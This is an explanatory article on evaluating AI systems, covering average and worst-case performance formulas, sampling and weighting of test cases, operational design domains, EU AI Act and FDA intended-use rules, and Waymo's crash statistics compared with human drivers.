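# Task-specific evaluation of AI systems, and why it fails when the tasks are unknown

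## What it means to test an AI system on a task

Testing an AI system on a task means giving it cases of that task, scoring how it handles them, and using the scores to predict how it will do once people rely on it. The purpose of the test is to make that prediction. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is making a forecast about cases it has not yet met. Similarly, universities care about entrance exam results because they think the results predict how applicants will do as students.

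The forecast is fairly easy for some systems, because the engineers know what the system is for, can collect cases like those it will handle, and can tell a right output from a wrong one. Other systems take whatever request a user types, so it is much less clear which cases belong in the test.

### Tasks, instances and two kinds of system

A camera above the conveyor belt in a parcel depot might read the address on each parcel and steer the parcel to a chute. The *task* is to get every parcel down the right chute. An *instance* is one case of the task, here a single parcel with its label at a particular angle. The *environment* is everything around the task that affects how it goes, such as the lamps, the speed of the belt, and rain that got into a delivery van. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, treat task and environment as a pair,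 the *task environment*. This makes sense because a camera that reads labels well under bright lamps may be useless under dim ones. *Performance* is a number for how well the system does the task.

Even a simple task has more instances than anyone can try. Burden's example is finding a path through a maze. Each combination of width, height, wall layout and goal position is a different instance, and the possible combinations are endless. So evaluators test on a sample of instances and hope that the sample resembles the rest.

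The parcel camera is a *single-purpose system*, also called narrow or task-specific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, uses "narrow AI" only for systems that do one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or classifying animal species. A *general-purpose system* does many different tasks. An example is an office agent, a program with access to a company's mail, files and calendar that takes any request from staff. In one week it might shorten a contract to one page, find out why a spreadsheet doesn't add up, and plan a farewell lunch for a colleague with a nut allergy. "Agent" here means a system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, so this one can send emails as well as draft them.

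A tester could list all of the parcel camera's jobs, but not the office agent's. Burden argues that users combine tasks freely, and the combinations soon become too numerous to list. He imagines someone asking for the solution to an equation in the form of a Latin poem.

Developers also build the two kinds of system differently. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes developers of a task-specific system as starting from a task and training the system on inputs paired with the right answers. Developers of a general-purpose language model train it to fill in missing words across a huge body of text, and what it learns is also useful for tasks that nobody trained it to do. The paper still classifies such a model as general-purpose after someone has tuned it to a single job.

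The border between narrow and general-purpose systems is not sharp. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, classes self-driving cars as narrow, although city streets are a very messy environment. A self-driving car counts as narrow because it has one task, but that doesn't make it easy to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes some programs that predict the shapes of biological molecules as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to several related problems.

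For testing, it is more useful to ask what people knew at *design time*, the period before deployment when they build the system and choose its tests. The depot's engineers knew then that the camera would sort parcels, but the makers of the office agent did not know about the farewell lunch. Bieger and colleagues' definition of a general-purpose system requires it to cope with tasks its designers did not foresee.

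### A formula for average performance

Burden builds on a formula that Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, set out in a survey of how the field tests its systems:

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

The letter π stands for the system under test, M is the set of problems it is supposed to handle, and μ is any one of those problems. A problem can be a single instance or a whole task, so the formula covers both the camera and the office agent. The frequency p(μ) is the share of all use that problem μ makes up, and the shares add up to 1. R(π, μ) is the system's score on that problem, and E stands for "expected value", the score the system would average over many attempts at the same problem. Φ is the sum of every problem's expected score multiplied by its frequency. This is a weighted average, so common problems count for more than rare ones.

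Suppose the depot sees three sorts of label and has two cameras to choose from. The figures are invented.

| Label | Share of parcels, p | Camera A, expected score | Camera B, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Torn | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Camera A's average is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.974. Camera B comes out at about 0.959. On *average-case performance* the depot should buy A. *Worst-case performance* is the lowest expected score on any problem in M:

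Φ_min(π, M) = min E[R(π, μ)]

By that measure A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.90, and the choice flips.

The worst-case formula does not include p, so an evaluator who cares only about the worst case does not need the frequencies. But leaving a rare problem out of M can make the worst-case figure worthless, even though it changes the average little. Suppose nobody thinks of torn labels at design time, so M contains only the other two sorts. Camera A's average then rises only from 0.974 to 0.982, while its worst case rises from 0.20 to 0.90.

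The worst case is one of several measures that take a single point from the ranked results. Hernández-Orallo also mentions the median, the first decile (the score that a tenth of the results fall below) and the best case, which is the highest expected score on any problem. He remarks that researchers who pick the test problems for their own method can end up reporting something close to the best case.

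Most published testing measures average performance. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) sorts more than 125 papers by approach and places 72 under benchmarking, in which evaluators run systems on a fixed set of problems and typically report an aggregate score. Only 13 belong to the safety-minded approach called "evals", in which evaluators often look for the worst things a system will do, and 10 to the tradition of formal verification and validation, which also focuses on extremes. The survey acknowledges that its selection may overrepresent benchmarking, but the gap is large enough to remain even if that overrepresentation is considerable.

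### What the expected value leaves out

The E in the formula averages over attempts because a system's results vary from one attempt to the next. A language model usually gives different answers to the same request, and even a camera may misread a label it read correctly a minute earlier. Averaging gives a stable number, but it has a drawback.

Two office agents that each attempt ten tasks ten times can have the same average success rate of 0.8 but fail in different ways. One might succeed on eight of its ten attempts at every task, while the other always succeeds on eight of the tasks and never on the other two. A manager can work with the second agent by giving those two tasks to a person, but the first might fail at any task on any day. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates such cases by reporting, next to the average, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds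 every time. The first agent would get 0 on this measure and the second 0.8.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoother measure for the same purpose. The paper doubles the agent's success rate on each task, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages over the tasks. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time contributes 0. The first agent scores 0.36 and the second scores 1. Because the measure reflects only consistency, an agent that failed every task on every attempt would also score 1.

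Hernández-Orallo's worst-case measure, Φ_min, selects the worst problem but still scores it by averaging over attempts. An agent that answers a request well 99 times and deletes the customer database on the hundredth can score well on both formulas, unless R treats the deletion as a disaster. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) instead uses the minimum over runs, along with the mean of the worst fifth, though both figures cover only runs that were carried out.

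### Three inputs from the evaluator

An evaluator can't compute Φ from the system alone, but must also specify which problems belong in the test (M), how often each one comes up (p), and what counts as doing well (R). In the depot, all three are available. The problems are the parcels on the belt, their frequencies can be found by counting for a week, and the system does well on a parcel if the parcel goes down the right chute.

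R has to be chosen carefully, because scores on different problems must be comparable before anyone adds them up. Hernández-Orallo points out that if one problem is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second will dominate the total, which is fine if both scores are in euros but probably a mistake otherwise. Burden also lets R be a list of numbers, such as one for success and one for safety. This keeps the two separate, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

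Evaluating a general-purpose system on *all* tasks still requires p. *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) states that the notion of all tasks is meaningless without a probability distribution. The no-free-lunch theorems, a group of results about search and learning, show why. If every possible problem is included, and the problems are weighted so that shuffling them changes nothing, then no method does better than any other on average, because its gains on some problems are offset by losses on others. Hernández-Orallo thinks people often misread these theorems as a verdict on AI research. Real problems come from physical processes and living creatures, and there is no reason to expect a problem and its exact opposite equally often. Some methods are therefore better than others for the problems people have, but this depends on how those problems are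 distributed, so evaluators have to specify the distribution.

The three inputs are hard to specify for the office agent. M would have to include requests that no one has thought of yet. The frequencies p depend on what the staff turn out to want, which may change once they find out what the agent can do. It isn't obvious what R should be for the farewell lunch. The dispute over testing general-purpose systems is largely about whether M, p and R exist for them at design time, and what to do if they don't.

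### Watching behaviour and looking inside

An evaluator can obtain R in two ways. In a *black-box* test, or test of behaviour, the evaluator gives the system inputs and scores its outputs. In *white-box* evaluation, the evaluator studies the system's insides and works out from them how it will perform. This is quite practical for a program that plays noughts and crosses, because the evaluator can establish that it never loses by reading the code, without playing a game. Hernández-Orallo also cites English draughts, which the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer solved.

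An argument based on how a system works internally can cover cases that nobody has tested. A proof that a draughts program plays perfectly holds for every position, including those that have never come up in play, while a thousand wins are evidence only about those games and possibly similar ones.

White-box evaluation gets harder as systems get more complex, and Hernández-Orallo described a drift towards black-box testing before today's language models existed. Those models run on connection strengths adjusted by training, with no hand-written rules to read. The study of their inner workings is called *interpretability*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes those workings as poorly understood. Burden, Tešić and colleagues leave interpretability out of their definition of evaluation, though they grant that it may help to anticipate what a system will do. In practice,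 a "test" of an AI system nearly always means a test of its behaviour.

### Where the question came from

Hernández-Orallo's survey, which began as a lecture in 2014 and appeared in a journal in 2016, argued that specialised systems should be tested on tasks and general ones for abilities. According to Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues, the first workshop on evaluating general-purpose AI was held at the European Conference on AI in August 2016. The paper by Bieger and colleagues comes from that workshop. The call for the second workshop, EGPAI (2017), stated the difficulty: a truly intelligent system should be flexible enough for many different tasks, some of which "may not be known until after the system is deployed".

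At the time, this question mostly concerned systems that people hoped to build. Companies have since put such systems into everyday use, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that it is still difficult to get test results that apply in real settings and predict worst-case risks.

People who take the difficulty seriously disagree about the remedy. Wang and colleagues want regulators to target particular uses and their effects, which would again give evaluators a definite task to test. Hernández-Orallo and Burden would measure the abilities underlying performance on many tasks and use them to predict how a system will do on a new one. Speakers at another workshop, in December 2016, agreed that evaluators should directly test how systems handle novelty by giving them tasks that were not in their training. When a single failure could be catastrophic,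 engineers in the verification tradition look for guarantees about a system's behaviour. Those guarantees require an understanding of how the system works, which evaluators cannot get from test scores alone.

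## How single-purpose systems are tested

All of these remedies address problems with general-purpose systems. For a system with one job, engineers have an older method, which is to use what they know about the task to model its environment, pick representative situations and test the system in those. This can predict performance very well under the conditions Bieger and colleagues give: the engineers know how the task environment varies, or can control the variation well enough, and the system has no real need to adapt. The parcel depot meets these conditions, since its managers chose the lamps and the belt.

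### The comparison with aircraft

Aircraft designers use the most developed form of the method. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an airliner that must carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours. Engineers use physics to turn that job into requirements for the aircraft. They then run simulations, varying the wind speed, air pressure, runway length or angle of descent to see how the aircraft behaves.

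The engineers know what each of these changes means. If a design becomes unstable in a stronger wind, they can work out why and draw some conclusions about winds they haven't simulated. They test the aircraft at the edges of its operating range as well as well within it. Airlines later consider the same variables, checking the weather, distance and cargo before they assign a plane to a flight.

Thórisson and colleagues tell this story to complain that AI has nothing like it. Researchers pick test tasks case by case, and no theory relates one task to another, so a score on a board game is little help in predicting a score on answering questions. For a single-purpose system, though, engineers can calculate some effects of the working conditions, such as how belt speed affects a camera's image. If the depot's belt moves at 2 metres per second and the camera's shutter stays open for a thousandth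 of a second, the image smears by 2 millimetres, which is enough to blur small print. Cutting the exposure to a tenth of that reduces the smear to 0.2 millimetres. But no equation gives the amount of smear that the trained software will tolerate, so the engineers have to measure it.

### Stating the domain and listing what matters

The first step is to write down the *operating domain*, the range of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. For the camera, this might be a belt speed of up to 2 metres per second, at least 500 lux of light on the belt, parcels no taller than 60 centimetres, and addresses in the Latin alphabet. Someone can check each of these limits. A phrase like "normal depot conditions" would be useless, because after a failure nobody could tell whether the camera had been inside its domain.

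Next the engineers list the variables that affect performance within those limits. Some, like the smear, come from physics. Others come from the people who sort parcels by hand, who know that tape across a postcode causes trouble. To find out how much a variable matters, the engineers change it and keep the rest fixed, for example by running the same hundred parcels under the camera at four belt speeds. Thórisson and colleagues explain more generally that unless the task and its environment stay constant, an evaluator can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the system or its surroundings.

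### How often each condition occurs

The engineers also need the frequencies, p. Software engineers had a name for them long before the current debate. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, set out a systematic way to find a program's *operational profile*, a quantitative description of how people will use it. Musa worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and his examples came from telephones. In slides from 1999, Musa (1999) showed part of the profile of a phone service:

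| Operation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 |
| Fax call | 0.15 |

These three operations, from a longer list, account for half of all use, so a team that tests in proportion to use will devote half its effort to them. If a deadline cuts testing short, the operations customers rely on most will have had the most tests. Musa's slides also mention using the profile to reduce the number of operations that hardly anyone uses. Only when a system has a settled purpose can engineers shrink the set of problems M in this way, as well as sample from it.

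A profile by operation is fairly coarse. *Operational profiles*, a set of course slides from the University of Washington, defines the ideal profile as a probability density over the program's entire input space, representing how inputs will arrive over the software's lifetime. Nobody can write down that density for a camera whose inputs are all possible photographs of parcels, so engineers group similar inputs and estimate each group's share.

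The number of groups grows quickly. Three label conditions, three levels of light, four angles and two belt speeds make 72 combinations, and a hundred photographs of each would come to 7,200. Multiplying the shares of individual conditions gives the share of a combination only if the conditions are independent. Suppose 5% of labels are torn and 10% of parcels pass under dim light. Multiplying gives 0.5% for torn labels in dim light. But if rain tears the labels and rainy afternoons are also dark, half of the torn labels might turn up in dim light, making the true share 2.5%. Engineers therefore count combinations directly where they can. They merge groups that the camera handles equally well and keep the others separate.

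Frequency of use is also a poor guide to importance. An emergency stop might make up a millionth of a machine's use, so a test plan based strictly on frequency would almost never include it. Teams usually allocate tests for such functions separately.

### Choosing the test cases

Suppose the depot can afford to photograph 1,000 parcels and have a person check the camera's reading of each. The question is which 1,000.

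Testing a system on the most common problems covers as much of its actual use as possible with a given number of cases. Hernández-Orallo calls this approach naive because developers can guess which problems will be tested and build the system around them. In the extreme case, which he calls the "big switch", a program recognises each test problem and returns a stored answer. He recommends drawing test problems from a very large set, or at least keeping them secret until the evaluation.

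*Random sampling* draws each kind of case with a probability equal to its frequency in use. At the depot, a computer could pick parcels off the belt at random. The engineers don't need to know which groups of parcels exist or how common each one is, because the belt already carries them in the right proportions. This is the safest choice when evaluators can sample from real use and don't fully trust their list of variables, since the sample can include things nobody thought to list. Its weakness is that most of the sample will be ordinary cases. If 5% of labels are torn, about 50 of the 1,000 photographs will show a torn one.

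In *stratified sampling*, evaluators decide beforehand how many cases to take from each group, then weight the results. This method is better when they know the groups and their shares, particularly when they need a reliable figure for a small group.

When problems don't fall into obvious groups, Hernández-Orallo suggests *diversity-driven sampling*, a close relative of stratified sampling. The evaluator describes every problem by a few features, uses a program to cluster similar problems, and samples from each cluster, on the reasoning that testing one of two nearly identical problems covers both. In his illustration, the clusters contain 60, 20, 70, 110 and 30 problems, and the evaluator takes ten from each. Because ten results represent 110 problems in one cluster and 20 in another, the evaluator multiplies each cluster's result by its size. This method suits a large archive of unsorted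 photographs, but somebody has to choose the features, and two labels that look alike to an engineer may be quite different for the camera.

*Difficulty-driven sampling* concentrates on problems that are neither too easy nor too hard to be informative. Hernández-Orallo borrows the mathematics from *item response theory*, which psychologists use to design exams. It gives the probability that a test-taker of proficiency θ answers an item correctly:

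P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates weak from strong test-takers, and c is the chance of guessing right. In one of his examples, a is 1.5, b is 3 and c is 0.1. Systems with proficiencies of 2.5 and 3.5 would succeed on that item about 39% and 71% of the time, so a modest number of such items will tell them apart. Systems with proficiencies of 5 and 6 would succeed about 96% and 99% of the time, so the item hardly distinguishes them. An adaptive test therefore gives harder items after a success and easier ones after a failure.

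For the depot, testing on a sample full of torn labels is the way to compare two good cameras, or to find the point at which one starts to fail. It's a bad way to get a headline figure, because it makes any camera look worse than it will be in use. The evaluator can correct for that by weighting each result by p/q, where p is how often such a case occurs in use and q is how often it occurs in the test. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. The correction needs accurate values of p, while random sampling from the belt doesn't need them.

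### Weighting the results

Take a depot that sorts its labels by condition. These figures are illustrative.

| Label | Share of parcels | Read correctly | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 99% | 69.30 |
| Worn | 25% | 95% | 23.75 |
| Torn | 5% | 80% | 4.00 |
| All | 100% | | 97.05 |

The contributions add up to an average performance Φ of 97.05%. An unweighted average of the three scores would be 91.3%, because it treats torn labels as a third of the traffic. That figure is correct for a hypothetical depot with equal numbers of each type of label, but it isn't a cautious estimate of Φ.

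Now suppose a wet winter changes the shares to 40% clear labels, 30% worn and 30% torn. The camera reads each kind of label as well as before, but its overall accuracy falls to 92.1%. It now misreads 790 of every 10,000 parcels, up from 295. An engineer who looked only at the overall score might spend weeks searching the software for a fault. The scores by group are worth keeping after the total is reported, because anyone who has them can calculate the new overall score as soon as the shares change, without testing the camera again.

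### Giving a margin of error

A test on 1,000 parcels gives an estimate, and a test on another 1,000 would give a slightly different one. Testers usually express this variation as a 95% margin of error, the distance from the true figure within which about 95 in 100 repetitions of the test would land. For a random sample, the margin is about 1.96 × √(Φ(1 − Φ)/n). With Φ at 0.9705 and n at 1,000, it is 1.05 percentage points.

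For a stratified sample the margin depends on how the evaluator divides the cases. If W is a group's share, s its score and m the number of cases from it, the margin is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of W² × s(1 − s)/m over the groups. Four ways of spending the same 1,000 photographs compare as follows, with margins in percentage points:

| Scheme | Clear / worn / torn cases | Margin, all parcels | Margin, torn labels |
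|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 700 / 250 / 50 | 1.05 | about 11 |
| Stratified, in proportion to use | 700 / 250 / 50 | 1.01 | 11.1 |
| Stratified, equal groups | 333 / 333 / 334 | 0.97 | 4.3 |
| Stratified, best for the total | 483 / 378 / 139 | 0.89 | 6.6 |

Stratifying in proportion to use barely reduces the margin compared with a random draw. Equal groups give a slightly smaller margin for the total and a much smaller one for torn labels. In the last row, the number of cases in each group is proportional to the group's share times the spread of its results, √(s(1 − s)). This gives the smallest possible margin for the total, but it requires a rough idea of the scores beforehand, perhaps from a pilot test.

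Testing more torn labels helps more than the table shows. When the engineers reweight their old results for the wet winter, both samples give an estimate of 92.1%, but the margin is 3.4 points for the sample with 50 torn labels and 1.5 points for the sample with equal groups. Rare conditions are worth extra test cases partly because they may become more common.

These margins cover only random sampling error. They assume that the shares are right, and the shares are often the least reliable numbers in the calculation. If the engineers counted parcels during a dry week, and over the whole year 10% of labels are torn and 65% are clear, true performance is 96.1%. That error of nearly one percentage point is as large as the sampling margin, and photographing more parcels from the same dry week would not reduce it. The scores within each group can be wrong in the same way, if the torn labels in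 the test were less badly torn than usual.

### Keeping the system inside its domain

A forecast for one set of conditions is of little use if the system then works in another. Bieger and colleagues mention the obvious precaution of using a system only in situations where its evaluators found that it behaves to specification. At the depot, a light sensor can stop the belt when a lamp fails, and a clerk can count the labels in each condition every week and compare their shares with those in the test.

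The managers can also narrow the domain. Suppose the camera sends every torn label to a person. It reads 97.9% of the remaining parcels correctly under the original shares and 97.3% in the wet winter, so most of the drop disappears. But the staff have more work, because they used to see 5% of parcels and now see 30%. The camera must also recognise torn labels. The engineers must test this second task too, because a torn label that the camera mistakes for a clear one never reaches a person.

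Task-specific evaluation works well for single-purpose systems largely because engineers test for a certain set of conditions and then arrange the workplace so that those conditions hold.

### Scenario-based testing of automated driving

Makers of automated vehicles can't control the roads, but they can choose the conditions in which their vehicles drive themselves. They call these conditions the *operational design domain*. It might consist of motorways with separated carriageways, in daylight, below a certain speed and without snow. The vehicle has to detect when it is about to leave the domain and then hand over to a driver or stop safely.

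Within the domain, test engineers build their tests from *scenarios*, short stretches of traffic with a beginning and an end. They first describe a scenario in words, such as "a slower car cuts in ahead". Then they name the variables (both cars' speeds, the gap, the grip of the road) and give each a range, ideally based on recordings of real traffic. Finally, they pick exact values and run the case in simulation, on a test track or on the road.

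Some of these variables have the kind of meaning that wind speed has for an aircraft engineer. If the vehicle closes on the other car at v metres per second, takes t seconds to react and can brake at a metres per second squared, it needs a gap of at least

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

to avoid a collision by braking, assuming the other car holds its speed. With a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a reaction time of half a second, the vehicle needs about 11 metres on a dry road that allows braking at 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows 5, it needs 15. A collision after a cut-in at 8 metres therefore says little about the quality of the driving software, which braking couldn't have saved. A collision after one at 40 metres is a serious fault. The engineers can interpret each result, and they know roughly where the difficult cases lie before running any.

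They use that knowledge to choose the cases, since most driving is uneventful and a random sample would be mostly empty road. Suppose recordings show that one cut-in in 200 leaves a gap below 15 metres. A random draw of 10,000 cut-ins would contain about 50 of those. The engineers could instead make half of the 10,000 tight. If the vehicle crashes in 100 of the 5,000 tight cases and in none of the others, the raw crash rate is 1%. Weighted by how often tight cut-ins happen, it is 0.01%, or one in 10,000 cut-ins. Both numbers come from the same test, and quoting the raw one as a forecast would overstate the danger a hundredfold. (Zero crashes in the other 5,000 cases also doesn't prove a rate of zero, which matters a great deal when those cases are 99.5% of the traffic.)

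The approach depends on the simulator. Hernández-Orallo notes that labelled examples of real scenes are expensive in tasks like spotting pedestrians, and that virtual simulators have become a common source of test problems. He also warns that programs that generate test problems tend to produce unusable or "Frankenstein" cases, which combine features that would never occur together on a real road. The braking formula also covers only what happens after the vehicle has detected the other car. Testers have to measure whether its cameras can pick out a grey trailer against a grey sky, as with the smeared label, and a simulated sky may differ from a real one in ways that affect the result.

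### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act puts a version of this method into law for *high-risk* systems, which include software that screens job applicants and some safety components of regulated products. Its central concept is the *intended purpose*. Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, an annotated copy of the law, defines this as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A well-written intended purpose is very close to an operating domain.

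*Article 9* of the European Commission's online text, which includes the amendments of July 2026, sets the testing rule. Before providers sell a high-risk system or put it into service, they must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. In the formula, the provider must choose R and the passing score before seeing any results, so that it can't test first and then report whichever measure came out well. For the depot, a probabilistic threshold might be 95% confidence that the camera reads at least 96% of labels. If the camera read 97.05% of labels in a test of 1,000 random parcels, the lower confidence limit would be about 96.2%, so it would just pass.

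*Article 10*, on the European Commission's site, requires test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. For example, the test data for a camera used in Finnish depots needs to include photographs from Finnish winters. *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's lifecycle, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

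None of these articles specifies a number. The provider describes the purpose, proposes the measures and sets the thresholds, subject to the test of what is "appropriate". That is probably unavoidable in a law that covers everything from exam marking to lifts, but it leaves room for a vendor to comply on paper with a system that performs badly. A declared accuracy of 97.05% would be correct for the first depot but would mislead a buyer with 30% of its labels torn. Declaring the accuracy for each group would serve both buyers, because each could weight the figures by the share of its own labels in each group, but Article 15 doesn't clearly require this.

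The rules also don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside the regulated products in Annex I. Separate obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes part of the difficulty to late technical standards, which would tell providers how to meet requirements like "appropriate" accuracy. A guide from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, lists the draft standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as still in development.

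Under the preamble to the same regulation, a system has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems solely for automation or service efficiency don't count. On that reading, a camera that sorts parcels on a conveyor belt has no safety function, but a similar camera that stops the belt when a hand comes too close does.

### Intended use in American law

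The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses a similar idea called *intended use*. The legal definition, in eCFR's *§ 801.4 Meaning of intended uses* (2021), refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from the product's label, advertising and design, and from the circumstances in which the firm distributes it. A firm therefore can't avoid testing for a use by leaving it off the label while its salespeople recommend it.

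A device's intended use determines what evidence the FDA expects. In the *510(k)* procedure, a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains that an AI device can qualify by comparison with a device that has no AI, if the two have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The draft also recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant groups of patients similarly, by race, ethnicity, sex and age. Like stratification by label, this can reveal a bad result for a small group that a good average would hide.

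The draft is not binding, and even the final version, which the FDA has yet to finish, would contain recommendations that makers may meet in other ways. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made the final version a top priority for the coming fiscal year, along with a first draft of advice on generative AI.

Both legal systems have to deal with uses that a product's maker didn't plan. Under the American definition, a firm's knowledge that doctors are using its approved device for a new purpose doesn't by itself create a new intended use. If a maker tests a scanner's software on adults and hospitals begin to use it on children, the intended use and the tested set M can stay the same while the real mix of patients changes. The European Act goes further on paper, since Article 9 requires providers of high-risk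 systems to estimate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and evaluate further risks that show up in data from the system's use after sale. But the accuracy thresholds in the same article refer to the intended purpose, so a provider can meet them without testing the system on a use it foresaw but didn't intend.

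## What deployed single-purpose systems show

A system that meets an accuracy threshold before sale may not meet it in use. Some single-purpose systems have now been in use long enough to check how well they perform. Waymo's driverless taxis have done well in the places where the company lets them drive, but a hospital alarm for sepsis did much worse than its maker's figures suggested.

### Waymo's crash record

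Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
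| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury counts cover everyone involved, inside or outside the taxi, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it doesn't yet have enough miles to do so.

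The method comes from Waymo's peer-reviewed papers, which cover fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues (2024) found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports its main result as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed near 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

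The human crash rates come from police records. Waymo takes crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and divides by the miles people drove there. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the Phoenix benchmark and 6.71 on the San Francisco one, so Waymo weights each area's rate by the miles its own cars drove there. This is the weighted average Φ again, applied to human drivers but with Waymo's p. For the five cities, it gives the 3.77 in the table. A plain average would be 4.17, which would make Waymo look better than it should.

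Waymo also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human benchmark to account for them. This correction makes the reduction larger, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%. The airbag figures have no such correction and show a reduction of 82%.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. These are injury crashes over the full 271.3 million miles:

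| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

About half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars are front-to-rear, compared with a sixth for human drivers. In most of these, another driver probably ran into the Waymo car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

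### An outside check and its limits

Teoh and his co-authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. To deal with the reporting problem, they left the human figures unchanged, read the accounts of automated vehicles' crashes from 2021 to 2024, and excluded those that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only 22% of the 736 crashes, from all companies, remained.

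After exclusions, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 crashes, the margin of error on that 68% reduction runs from about 60% to about 76%. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. This analysis and Waymo's aren't fully independent, because both rely on crash reports that companies file with the federal government and on mileage that Waymo supplies.

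The IIHS results also differ by city. Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the IIHS rate also counts crashes without injuries, and the two figures cover different periods. A single percentage for "safer than humans" is therefore unclear unless it comes with a statement of which crashes it counts.

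Waymo's record leaves out some kinds of driving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that its driverless cars stayed off freeways during the IIHS study period, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow. The newspaper also notes that the taxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and the airbag figures show about the same reduction. That's a good answer, but it doesn't show how much of the injury reduction comes from empty seats.

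The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk or half asleep, in cars of every age. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that an insurance study found Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

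### Why the operating domain matters

These figures would be hard to interpret if the taxis could go anywhere. Waymo decides which streets its cars may use, so researchers can compare them with human drivers on the same kinds of road. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described human benchmarks tailored to each operating domain. The cars can also contact staff for help with an unusual scene, so the figures measure the combined performance of the cars and those staff.

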